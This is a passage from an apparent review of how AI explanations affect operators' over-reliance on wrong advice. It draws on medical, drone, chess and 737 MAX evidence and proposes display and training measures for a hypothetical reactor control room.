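For each case, the students divided 100% probability among the five answers, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided it again. They earned more when they put a higher probability on the right answer, so they had a reason to report what they believed. The AI was right in about 73% of cases. Some students saw a single recommendation and others saw probabilities for the options. Half of each group also received a written explanation.

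The table shows the average probability that students finally put on the right answer:

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |
| All cases, weighted | | | +3.3 points |

The explanations helped overall but made results worse in more than a quarter of the cases. If we treat these probabilities as decisions, the formula above implies that the explanations stop being worthwhile once following wrong advice is about 3.5 times as harmful as ignoring right advice.

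Explanations did the most harm when a student's first choice was right and the AI was wrong. These students assigned a final probability of 35.7% to the right answer without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised that probability from 74.6% to 88.4%. Experienced control room operators might be in the first situation more often than the second, though the experiment can't show this.

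Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. A student who considers all five answers equally likely, then gives the AI's answer an 85% probability, has treated the AI as 85% accurate. This estimate comes closer to measuring over-trust than acceptance rates do.

| How accurate students treated the AI as being | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
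| When it was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| When it was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was, but this figure covers only the cases where the AI was right. In the same cases, students without explanations overestimated its accuracy by 10.9 points, so explanations added about four points to existing over-trust. Some of the overestimation may have been reasonable, since a student with good medical knowledge should put more weight on advice that makes sense.

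The experiment also tested whether showing uncertainty would help. When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 points if it gave a single answer, though the smaller drop could be chance. Khanna and colleagues conclude that combining probabilities with explanations backfires, but their figures support a weaker claim. Among students who saw explanations, those given probabilities were more accurate on wrong advice than those given a single answer (11.6% against 7.3%). The single-answer group was also less accurate without explanations, so its accuracy had less room to fall. The paper's tables also give different counts of wrong-advice cases for the probability groups, 516 in one and 649 in another.

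In a smaller trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different explanations or none (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Misleading explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

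### Physicians and laypeople looking at skin

Experience might protect people from a persuasive explanation. Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Roxana Daneshjou and co-authors tested this in an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. According to DHInsights (2026), a health technology news site, the kinds of help they received included a plain AI prediction and explanations written by a language model.

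According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), the written explanations gave laypeople both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy, which rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, laypeople gain on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. Part of both changes may come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale.

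In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu points out that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. In a plant, these would be new operators, who have the most to learn from an explanation but are the least able to check it.

Other medical studies suggest that expertise is a less reliable protection against over-trust. In Senoner and colleagues' 2024 experiment, radiologists overruled fewer of the AI's errors when they had heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a study in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with written explanations, visual ones, both or neither. Written explanations led to over-reliance. Some of them paired correct observations with a wrong diagnosis, and these also misled people into agreeing with the AI.

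A reactor assistant could mislead an operator in the same way. It might correctly report that the main thermometer's reading is 188 °C and rising by 1.5 °C a minute, but wrongly diagnose a coolant failure. An operator who checks both figures will find that they match the screen and may take this as confirming the diagnosis, although a drifting thermometer would produce the same readings.

### A dashboard or a conversation

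Written explanations increasingly come as conversations. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational explanations with a dashboard based on the same evidence. An AI classified data from drones and their ground stations as normal or as a type of cyberattack. The 57 participants had to have experience with AI or machine learning but did not need experience operating drones.

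One group saw only the AI's verdicts. Another could open a dashboard with contribution scores, counterfactuals, general trends and a tool for changing the inputs. A third could ask a chatbot, built on a Llama 3.1 model, which ran the same tools and summarised the results in sentences. Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event, when no urgent response was needed. The AI was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six.

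| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70% of the time. Chatbot users were right about that often, and dashboard users slightly more often. Chatbot users rated their explanations as more useful than dashboard users did (4.10 against 3.90). The two groups reported almost identical trust (4.23 against 4.20), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

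The table also allows a rough estimate of how much wrong advice each group accepted. If every decision was a simple agree or disagree, then

agreement − correct decisions = 0.3 × (2w − 1)

where w is the share of wrong verdicts accepted and 0.3 is the share of verdicts that were wrong. This gives about 70% with the verdict only, 70% with the dashboard and 80% with the conversation. Acceptance of right verdicts comes out at about 76%, 93% and 93%.

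On this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept right advice without making them accept more wrong advice overall, but its RSR fell by half. The two measures can differ because RSR leaves out alerts where the participant's first answer was wrong. RSR is also based on few decisions, since at most six alerts per person could count towards it. Both measures suggest more over-reliance with the conversation than with the verdict alone, but the evidence that the dashboard increased over-reliance is weaker.

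The significance tests compared all three groups at once, so they don't establish that the conversation was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues also chose alerts for which the AI's stated confidence didn't indicate whether it was right. This prevented participants from relying on confidence instead of the explanation, but a real system might give operators a more useful cue.

### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

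One proposed reason for over-trust is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Khanna and colleagues found that, before seeing any advice, students who were due to receive explanations expected to learn slightly more from the AI than other students did. The difference was clear only in cases where the coming advice was right.

Matschak and colleagues studied the same mechanism in an online experiment in which 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Some saw which features had contributed to each prediction. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But it also made people trust the AI's competence more and assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with more negative consultations. For example, if the direct effect prevented six mistakes and the increased trust caused eight, an overall comparison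 would show only two extra mistakes. The experimenters varied the explanations but not trust or responsibility, so the evidence that these two caused the mistakes is weaker than the evidence about the explanations themselves.

Khanna and colleagues express the persuasive effect mathematically. In terms of odds, their model says:

odds after the advice = odds before × strength of the advice × e^(λq)

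Here q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the person is swayed. In the reactor example, suppose an operator gives coolant failure a 30% chance, and the AI, which is right 85% of the time, diagnoses coolant failure. The advice alone should raise the operator's estimate to 71%. If a well-written explanation doubles those odds, the estimate becomes 83%.

In this model, explanations seem equally good whether the AI is right or wrong. A language model can write plausible reasons for either diagnosis, so the explanation pushes the operator towards 83% in both cases. An explanation improves judgement when it is more convincing for right advice than for wrong advice, which can happen if the operator is able to test it. For example, the explanation might cite low coolant flow when the operator can see the flow meter. If the reading agrees, the explanation might deserve four times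 the weight, which raises the estimate to 91%. If it disagrees, the explanation might deserve a quarter of the weight, and the estimate drops to 38%.

A false sense of understanding can also lead people to stop investigating. Xu, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says that a fluent explanation "can make an answer feel more reasonable without making it more correct". In the drone study, people rated the chatbot as more useful than the dashboard but made no better decisions with it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's coherent summaries encouraged people to accept an explanation without inspecting the data behind it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record what people inspected.

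### The effort of checking

The remaining mechanism is the effort needed to verify the automation's output, which an earlier review cited by Romeo and Conti linked to over-reliance. Their own review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants found that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

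A simple model shows how effort and trust combine. An operator has reason to check the AI if

p × d × L > k

where p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and k is the cost of checking in time and attention. Operators don't calculate this during an upset, but they do make the trade-off. Suppose d is 80% and L is 100 units:

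| Display | p | Benefit of checking (p × d × L) | Cost of checking (k) | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only, second thermometer two screens away | 15% | 12 | 10 | Yes |
| Advice with a persuasive written reason, thermometer two screens away | 5% | 4 | 10 | No |
| The same advice and reason, thermometer reading beside them | 5% | 4 | 2 | Yes |

In the second row, the explanation raises the operator's trust without making checking easier, so the operator stops checking. In the third row, the operator trusts the AI just as much but still checks because checking takes only a glance.

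In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), online participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer just as well without an explanation. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld that similarly found that, in most applications, explanations did not help people and AI together do better than either alone unless they helped people verify the answer.

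Some results that look favourable to explanations don't show whether explanations increase over-trust. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. But balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless lesions. It doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so over-reliance could have risen or fallen. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, found that medical experts who saw example-based explanations endorsed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Operators in the invented plant do this with and without explanations, but they over-rely more when they have explanations.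 The finding supports explanations only if the gap between the two endorsement rates is wider than in a group without explanations.

### Can the cost of checking explain the conflicting results?

The table compares five results by what people could check:

| Participants and explanation | What they could check it against | Effect on responses to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens factory workers, heatmaps | The marked component and a reference picture | Accepted 3% instead of 14% |
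| Radiologists, heatmaps | A shadow that is hard to judge by eye | Accepted 49% instead of 42% |
| Medical students, written reasons | Mainly their own partial knowledge | Put 4.9 points less on the right answer |
| Laypeople, written reasons about skin images | Very little | Accuracy fell by about 21% |
| Primary care physicians, the same task | Their clinical training | Accuracy held steady |

The pattern fits the account well, and so does the effect of expertise, because knowledge makes checking easier. But this remains a hypothesis, because anyone filling in the middle column already knows the results, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

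Michigan Engineering, the University of Michigan's engineering college, describes a 2023 *JAMA* study in which clinicians received advice from deliberately biased models. The explanations showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians recover from the bad advice. This fault in the AI's method was easy to see, but clinicians still had to know what it implied for the diagnosis. Control room operators who misread importance scores had a similar difficulty. For checking to be easy, people probably need to check the answer itself against something they already know how to read.

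Very little of this evidence comes from industry. Apart from the Siemens workers, who inspected images, the people who received wrong advice in these experiments were doctors, students, laypeople, online participants or people with AI experience. Neither the study of copper and pulp operators nor the formaldehyde-plant experiment isolated the effect of explanations on decisions.

Plant operators may respond quite differently from the people in these experiments. They know their process far better than a medical student knows a new case, and they can often check another instrument. They also work with the same AI for months, while participants in most of the experiments used one for a single session. Over that time, operators could learn where the AI fails, or they could stop checking it.

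A plant with a simulator could test the cost-of-checking account directly by varying the explanation and the ease of checking separately. These invented figures show the share of wrong advice that operators would accept if the account were correct:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second thermometer on another screen | 40% | 60% |
| Second thermometer beside the advice | 25% | 15% |

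The explanation does harm in the top row and helps in the bottom row. A plant with these results should move the thermometer to where operators can easily check it before spending money on better explanations. If over-reliance rose in both rows, easy checking would not be enough to prevent it, and the plant would have reason to show operators the AI's advice and the instrument readings without the explanation.

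## Ways to keep operators from accepting wrong advice

Showing a second thermometer's reading beside the AI's warning makes a wrong warning easier to catch, but only if the operator looks at the reading. Designers can encourage operators to check by showing how confident the AI is, asking for the operator's own judgement first, presenting evidence against the advice, or pointing to a problem without recommending an action. Plants can also train operators to check. The experiments on these remedies involved students, online participants, doctors, pilots and chess players, but no control room operators.

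Many of these remedies can also make people more reluctant to accept correct advice. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations, 950 correct and 50 wrong, and a remedy cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20% and acceptance of correct advice from 95% to 90%. Operators now accept 10 fewer wrong recommendations but reject about 48 more correct ones. The remedy is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least about 4.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be true of advice to ignore an alarm, but probably not of the reactor's trip warning.

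### Confidence shown case by case

A decision aid can attach a probability to each output so that the operator knows which ones to check harder. The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that they match how often the AI turns out to be right. Suppose a plant reviews 100 of its AI's alarms:

| Probability on the label | Alarms | Proved true | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 19 | 63% | 3 points |
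| 75% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 5 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

About 45 of the 50 alarms marked 90% should have proved true. Chance would rarely move that number by more than four or so, which makes 35 good evidence that the AI is overconfident. The usual summary figure weights each gap by its share of the alarms:

calibration error = 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.50 × 20 ≈ 12 points

A system that understates its chance of error discourages operators from checking its advice. In the earlier example, finding the other thermometer to check the advice cost 10 units. If the advice was wrong, the check had an 80% chance of revealing the error, which would otherwise cost 100 units. If the system states a 10% chance of error when the true chance is 30%, the check appears to be worth 8 units and the operator would skip it, though it is actually worth 24.

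The plant could relabel the 90% alarms as 70%, but the alarms marked 75% also prove true 70% of the time, so the corrected label would no longer distinguish between the two groups. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because an AI that marked all 100 alarms "68% likely" would be perfectly calibrated on this record but would not help the operator decide which ones to check.

An engineer has to judge each warning in the record from the process data, because if the operator cuts the feed and the reactor doesn't trip, the warning looks false even though the cut may have prevented the trip. The AI's confidence figures may also be wrong when the operator needs them. For example, an AI that mistakes a drifting thermometer's reading for the real temperature can be 95% confident of a trip that isn't coming.

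Even an accurate confidence label may not improve decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the uninhabited-vehicle experiment with 131 students, participants knew that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. The label changed how readily they agreed with the advice but brought no overall benefit. The amount of detail on the display made no difference to how accurately they responded to the label, although the researchers had thought that "somewhat confident" might prompt people to consult the detailed display when they most needed it.

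One possible reason is that when advice has a 60% chance of being right, someone who rejects it without checking will be wrong more often than someone who accepts it. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, where low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Pilots who saw the AI's current confidence followed wrong advice less than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which was usually the right choice but meant they also rejected the advice that was correct.

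Other results are mixed. The same paper reviews 2014 experiments in which alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high", worked better than alarms with two levels. People in those experiments had a second task, as control room operators usually do, and may have needed the cue more. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to assess its own reliability. They report that people trusted it about 40% more than a baseline that classified equally well, and that team performance was 5% better. Trust rose far more than performance, which is a reason to measure both.

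Confidence labels are easy to add and quick to read, so they are practical in a control room. But copper and pulp operators have mistaken precision intervals for process limits, and they could misread a percentage just as easily. "7 of the last 10 alarms like this were real" may be clearer than "70%", although a plant would have to test that wording too.

### The operator's own judgement first

To avoid hasty conclusions, doctors have long used checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and the requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. These are cognitive forcing functions, which make a person think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether to follow the AI.

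The study's 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Five groups had help from a simulated AI, and a sixth had none. Two of the five saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The other three each had a different forcing function. One group had to click to see the suggestion, one had to give their own answer first, and one had to wait 30 seconds.

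Together, the forcing functions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary displays, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, so plant operators may not all benefit equally. Miller notes that the forcing functions made no significant difference to task performance.

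The more recent *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these designs separately. Online participants in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the AI's answer with the photographs or had to ask for it. Those who had to ask did so on 27% of the pairs, and when they did, they followed the advice more often than people who saw it automatically. They seemed to ask when they were unsure, which left them open to wrong advice. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct answers that would have helped them. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

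In another experiment, 86 people sometimes gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed. The table shows the share of all decisions:

| Outcome | Advice shown at once | Own answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | | 1.92% |
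| Correct decisions | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that holding advice back can reduce over-reliance but also increase under-reliance. When advice did appear, people kept their own right answer 84% of the time if the AI was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time if the AI was right.

The result for this design changes when all decisions are counted. People rejected right AI answers in 4.01% of decisions, down from 5.58%. But they agreed with wrong ones in 2.82%, up from 2.12%, because the 1.92% of shared mistakes went unchallenged. This means they accepted about 38% of the AI's wrong answers, up from about 28%. Each person saw only three wrong answers per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy on those pairs was significantly worse.

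Shared mistakes would be a serious problem at the reactor. If the operator and the AI both rely on the drifting thermometer, they will agree that the reactor is overheating, and a system that shows advice only when they disagree would show nothing. A plant that asks for the operator's judgement first should therefore display the AI's answer and the independent readings every time.

The other drawback is the extra time, which was 14 seconds per puzzle for hurried people in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. A quality inspector who takes five seconds per picture would inspect nearly 30% fewer pictures if a second look added two seconds to each. An operator deciding whether to stop a compressor for maintenance this week has plenty of time for a second look. Showing advice only on request is a poor choice for warnings, because an operator who hasn't noticed the problem has no reason to ask.

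### An aid that tests the operator's own idea

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes leaving out the recommendation. His "evaluative AI" shows evidence for and against each possibility, including the ones the person suggests. People can't fixate on a recommendation or accept it blindly if none is shown.

Miller bases the design on research into how experts make decisions. Experts use intuition to pick out a few likely hypotheses, then look for evidence on each in turn. Good decision makers look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. Miller wants the tool to help with the question about the world ("has the coolant failed?"), whereas an ordinary explanation answers a question about the AI ("why did it predict a trip?").

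*Visual Evaluative AI*, a 2024 tool for images, does this with weights of evidence. For the reactor the weight of one piece of evidence would be

weight = log₁₀ [ P(evidence | coolant failed) / P(evidence | thermometer drifting) ]

Take the difficult case where the coolant flow reads low but the second thermometer is normal. Using the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian network, an operator who suspects a coolant failure would see:

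| Evidence | Weight for a coolant failure |
|---|---|
| How often each fault has caused such a rise | −0.60 |
| Coolant flow reads low | +1.28 |
| Second thermometer reads normal | −0.98 |
| **Total** | **−0.30** |

A total of −0.30 means odds of 0.5, or a 33% chance that the coolant has failed. A conventional aid would display "Thermometer drift, 67% likely", and a busy operator might not investigate further. The weights show that two strong pieces of evidence conflict, which is a good reason to check something else, such as whether the coolant pump's motor is drawing current.

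The evidence for evaluative AI is still weak. Miller's paper is a position paper, and *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that the approach did not improve decision-making in its experiment. When Miller described the two styles of help to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred an adviser who gives an answer and defends it. But the audience had only heard the styles described. Buçinca and colleagues' participants, who had to do the extra thinking, liked the most effective versions least.

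Miller also argues that expert intuition is often fast and accurate, which is a reason not to force experienced operators through a fixed series of steps. He cites a 2003 study in which intuition beat step-by-step reasoning in diagnosing gastrointestinal disease. An aid that starts from the operator's hunch and tests it makes use of their experience.

An operator who never thinks of the right fault can't ask about it, though, so the screen should list other plausible faults without waiting for a question. Miller intends the method for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names critical infrastructure as a suitable field, also on the condition that there is time to explore, and acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Because the method needs time, it is a candidate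 for diagnosing a slow loss of efficiency, but not for use in the last few minutes before a trip.

### Reasons why the advice may be wrong

A less drastic change is to keep the recommendation and add a counter-explanation, a short reason why it might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) showed counter-explanations only to people who trusted the AI a great deal. The participants were laypeople who answered science questions and doctors recruited online who diagnosed written cases. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering before seeing the AI's answer, then learning the correct answer and rating their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

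Trust predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. (These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.)

When trust was above 8, a counter-explanation cut over-reliance by 10–23% across the two tasks and raised decision accuracy by 8–20%. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined fell by 19–36%, so people were not simply rejecting more advice, right or wrong. Confidence labels, by contrast, mostly shifted people's willingness to agree. Each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

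Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less. With an overconfident AI, highly trusting people who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them, perhaps because they stopped reading them closely. On the science questions, over-reliance also fell when highly trusting moments triggered a compulsory 10-second pause after the advice appeared, which gave people time to think about it. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance.

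A plant would struggle to copy the timing. Operators can't rate their trust after every alarm, and the five methods Srinivasan and Thomason tried for estimating trust from behaviour were poor at detecting high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, but a plant may need days to find out whether a warning was real. If software adjusts its display to the operator's trust, the operator should know.

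Alternatively, the state of the instruments could trigger a message. Whenever a trip warning depends mainly on one thermometer, the display could add "Thermometer drift would give the same warning. Second thermometer: 180 °C." An engineer can prepare the wording in advance, and operators can read it in three or four seconds. The message appears only when there is a specific reason to doubt the warning. Nobody has tested this version on operators.

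### Pointing to a problem without recommending an action

An AI can also show operators where to look and leave the diagnosis to them. In an account of their 2025 working paper, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 titled masters, from 55 countries. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at critical moments (an action signal). In others, it only marked these moments as important (an attention signal), and in the rest it gave no help.

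Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals helped more when they appeared, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals led players to slow down and think, and their later moves improved too. Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit that action signals did, but helped novices less.

Like the chess players who played worse after an action signal, plant operators would probably struggle with the steps that follow one. An operator told to "cut the feed" must then stabilise the reactor without having worked out what went wrong. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues similarly argue in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, also a study of chess, that the best move depends on the best follow-up, so a person who can't carry that out may do better with a different move.

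The chess experiment provides almost no evidence on whether attention signals protect people from wrong advice, because the AI's moves were highly accurate. The signals should help in principle, since they give the operator no recommendation to accept, but they can still direct someone to the wrong part of the plant. Chess also differs from plant operation because players see the whole board and have no faulty sensors or other alarms to deal with. During an alarm flood, an attention signal adds another alarm to those the operator already has.

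Poulidis and colleagues favour action signals when the signals are reliable and speed matters more than reflection. For an experienced operator with some time, a good attention signal would be specific, such as "Main thermometer and second thermometer disagree by 8 °C." This directs the operator to the check that distinguishes the two faults.

### Practice with failures, and feedback on trust

Operators rarely see a good AI fail. If it issues one trip warning a week and 5% are wrong, the plant gets two or three wrong warnings a year, and each of five shift crews sees one about every two years. A simulator can show a crew several wrong warnings in a morning.

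A useful training session would include a drifting thermometer, a fault the AI was never trained on, and a fault it doesn't warn about. Most of the AI's advice should still be right, or operators may learn to expect wrong advice only in training sessions. Afterwards the instructor can ask what each person checked and when, because someone who rejected wrong advice on a hunch hasn't learned how to detect it.

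The main reason for this training is that failures are rare at work, but there are reasons not to expect too much from it. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases does. The 131 students in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment received about 50 wrong recommendations in two hours and learned the right answer each time, but the more detailed display still didn't help them reject more wrong advice. Every student got this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much the feedback helped.

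Feedback about trust itself has done no better. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the same kind of task and told some participants, whenever their trust was inappropriate, to take their time and check the display carefully. Their use of the advice became no more accurate, and the feedback didn't increase the benefit of a more transparent display.

Srinivasan and Thomason's measures also responded to people's trust, but they gave a specific reason for doubt or made people wait, and a general reminder to be careful does neither. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests a plant should spend its training time on specific checks ("compare the two thermometers before cutting the feed") instead of warnings about over-trust.

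### An order of choice

A plant should first determine whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice does more harm. Where rejecting right advice is worse, as with the reactor's trip warning, the plant should avoid measures that make operators more sceptical in general and choose ones that help them tell right advice from wrong. The order of the measures below follows the limited evidence available, but the plant would have to test it with its own operators.

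For slow decisions, with hours or days available:

1. Put the independent readings next to the advice.
2. Have the operator record a suspected cause before seeing the AI's, then show both every time, even when they agree.
3. Show the evidence for and against each likely fault, including ones the operator didn't name.
4. Add a confidence figure once the plant's own record shows that it is calibrated and separates good advice from bad.

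For urgent decisions, with minutes or less:

1. Put the independent readings in the same line as the advice.
2. Add one short, prewritten reason for doubt when the advice depends on a single instrument or when instruments disagree.
3. Recommend an action only if the AI has a good record on that kind of upset. Otherwise, point to the readings that conflict.
4. Use a low-confidence label only if operators have practised a quick check to make when they see it.

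Compulsory waits, advice on request and asking for the operator's answer first do not belong on the list for urgent decisions. Practice with failures supports the methods on both lists, and matters most for urgent decisions because the operator must already know the right check when the alarm sounds.

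## What an explanation cannot do, and which safeguards are needed instead

The plant may still come to harm even if an explanation passes every faithfulness test and the operator reads it critically. The explanation describes how the model reached its output. It can't correct a false reading in the model's input, reveal a fault the model missed, or show that the plant has changed since training. Reading explanations also doesn't give operators practice at running the plant themselves.

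### When an instrument is wrong

If a reactor is at 180 °C but its main thermometer has drifted and reads 188 °C, a faithful explanation of the trip warning is "Main thermometer at 188 °C and rising by 1.5 °C a minute". This matches the model's computation exactly, but the temperature is wrong. A longer explanation would only repeat the false reading in more detail. The operator needs a measurement that the same fault can't have affected.

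A second thermometer may not be fully independent of the first. The two might share a transmitter or power supply, or a technician might have calibrated both against the same faulty reference. The second reading might also come from a soft sensor that calculates its estimate partly from the first thermometer's reading.

Two thermometers that disagree show that at least one is wrong, but not which. With three, the control system can use the middle value, so one bad thermometer does no harm. If each is badly wrong 1% of the time, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is

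3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Now let a tenth of those faults have a shared cause that affects all three thermometers together:

0.1% + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.12%

The risk is four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth thermometer of the same kind would hardly reduce the risk, but a different kind of measurement could. One example is the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the reactor, which is higher when the reactor is hot. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest checking AI output against alternative sensors, including those that measure vibration and voltage.

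### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents show the danger of automation that the crew doesn't know about and that acts on one faulty sensor. Skraaning and colleagues explain why Boeing added MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down. The aircraft's larger engines didn't fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made pilots more likely to angle the aircraft too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the new model to fly like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive. MCAS made up for the difference by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail whenever an angle-of-attack sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

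*The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) reports that the first aircraft crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, killing 189 people. The second crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157.

Boeing chose to keep information about MCAS from pilots. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails calling for its removal from the flight manual and training material, and the US regulator approved the removal. Boeing had also considered a warning light for an MCAS failure but later merged it with the failure indicator for a related system. It's unclear whether the original light would have helped, because MCAS was working as designed, but on a false reading.

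The table separates what disclosure to the crew could have changed from what additional sensors could have changed:

| Stage of the accident | Telling the crew about MCAS | Comparing several sensors |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor gives a false reading | No effect | Could reveal the disagreement |
| MCAS pushes the nose down | No effect | Could prevent it, if MCAS acts only when the sensors agree |
| The crew tries to work out what is happening | Could help a great deal | Removes the problem if MCAS never acts |
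| The crew corrects the stabiliser by hand | Could help, given practice and enough time | Removes the need if MCAS never acts |

A live explanation such as "Nose too high, MCAS lowering it" would have accurately described why the software was acting, even though the nose was not too high. The crew could still have learned from it which system was pushing the nose down. To show that MCAS was acting on a false reading, the display would also have needed a second sensor's reading.

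The timing of the second accident suggests that written disclosure was not enough. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash, which was more than four months before the second. This doesn't show that better disclosure would have failed, because a written notice is much weaker than simulator training or a clear display.

The case for redundancy is also partly conjecture. Skraaning and colleagues suggest only that hidden automation might have been safe with consistent input from several sensors, better sensor maintenance and a cockpit that didn't overload the pilots. In their 2022 article, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, they call the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". That describes the crews' situation well, but transparency alone would not have prevented the false activation.

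Operators also need disclosure when a system has redundant sensors. If an aircraft's software switches itself off because two sensors disagree, the crew has to fly without a function that the designers thought the aircraft needed. A reactor operator is in a similar position when an AI withdraws its advice because two thermometers disagree, so the display should show that the AI has withdrawn its advice and why.

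### When the AI misses a fault

A thermometer can also drift downwards, so that the display shows a steady 180 °C while the reactor passes 192 °C. The AI then issues no warning for anyone to question. Software could explain a low predicted risk as easily as a high one, but an AI that updates every minute makes 1,440 predictions a day, and no operator will read an explanation for each. The AI may also have no output for a fault that was absent from its training data.

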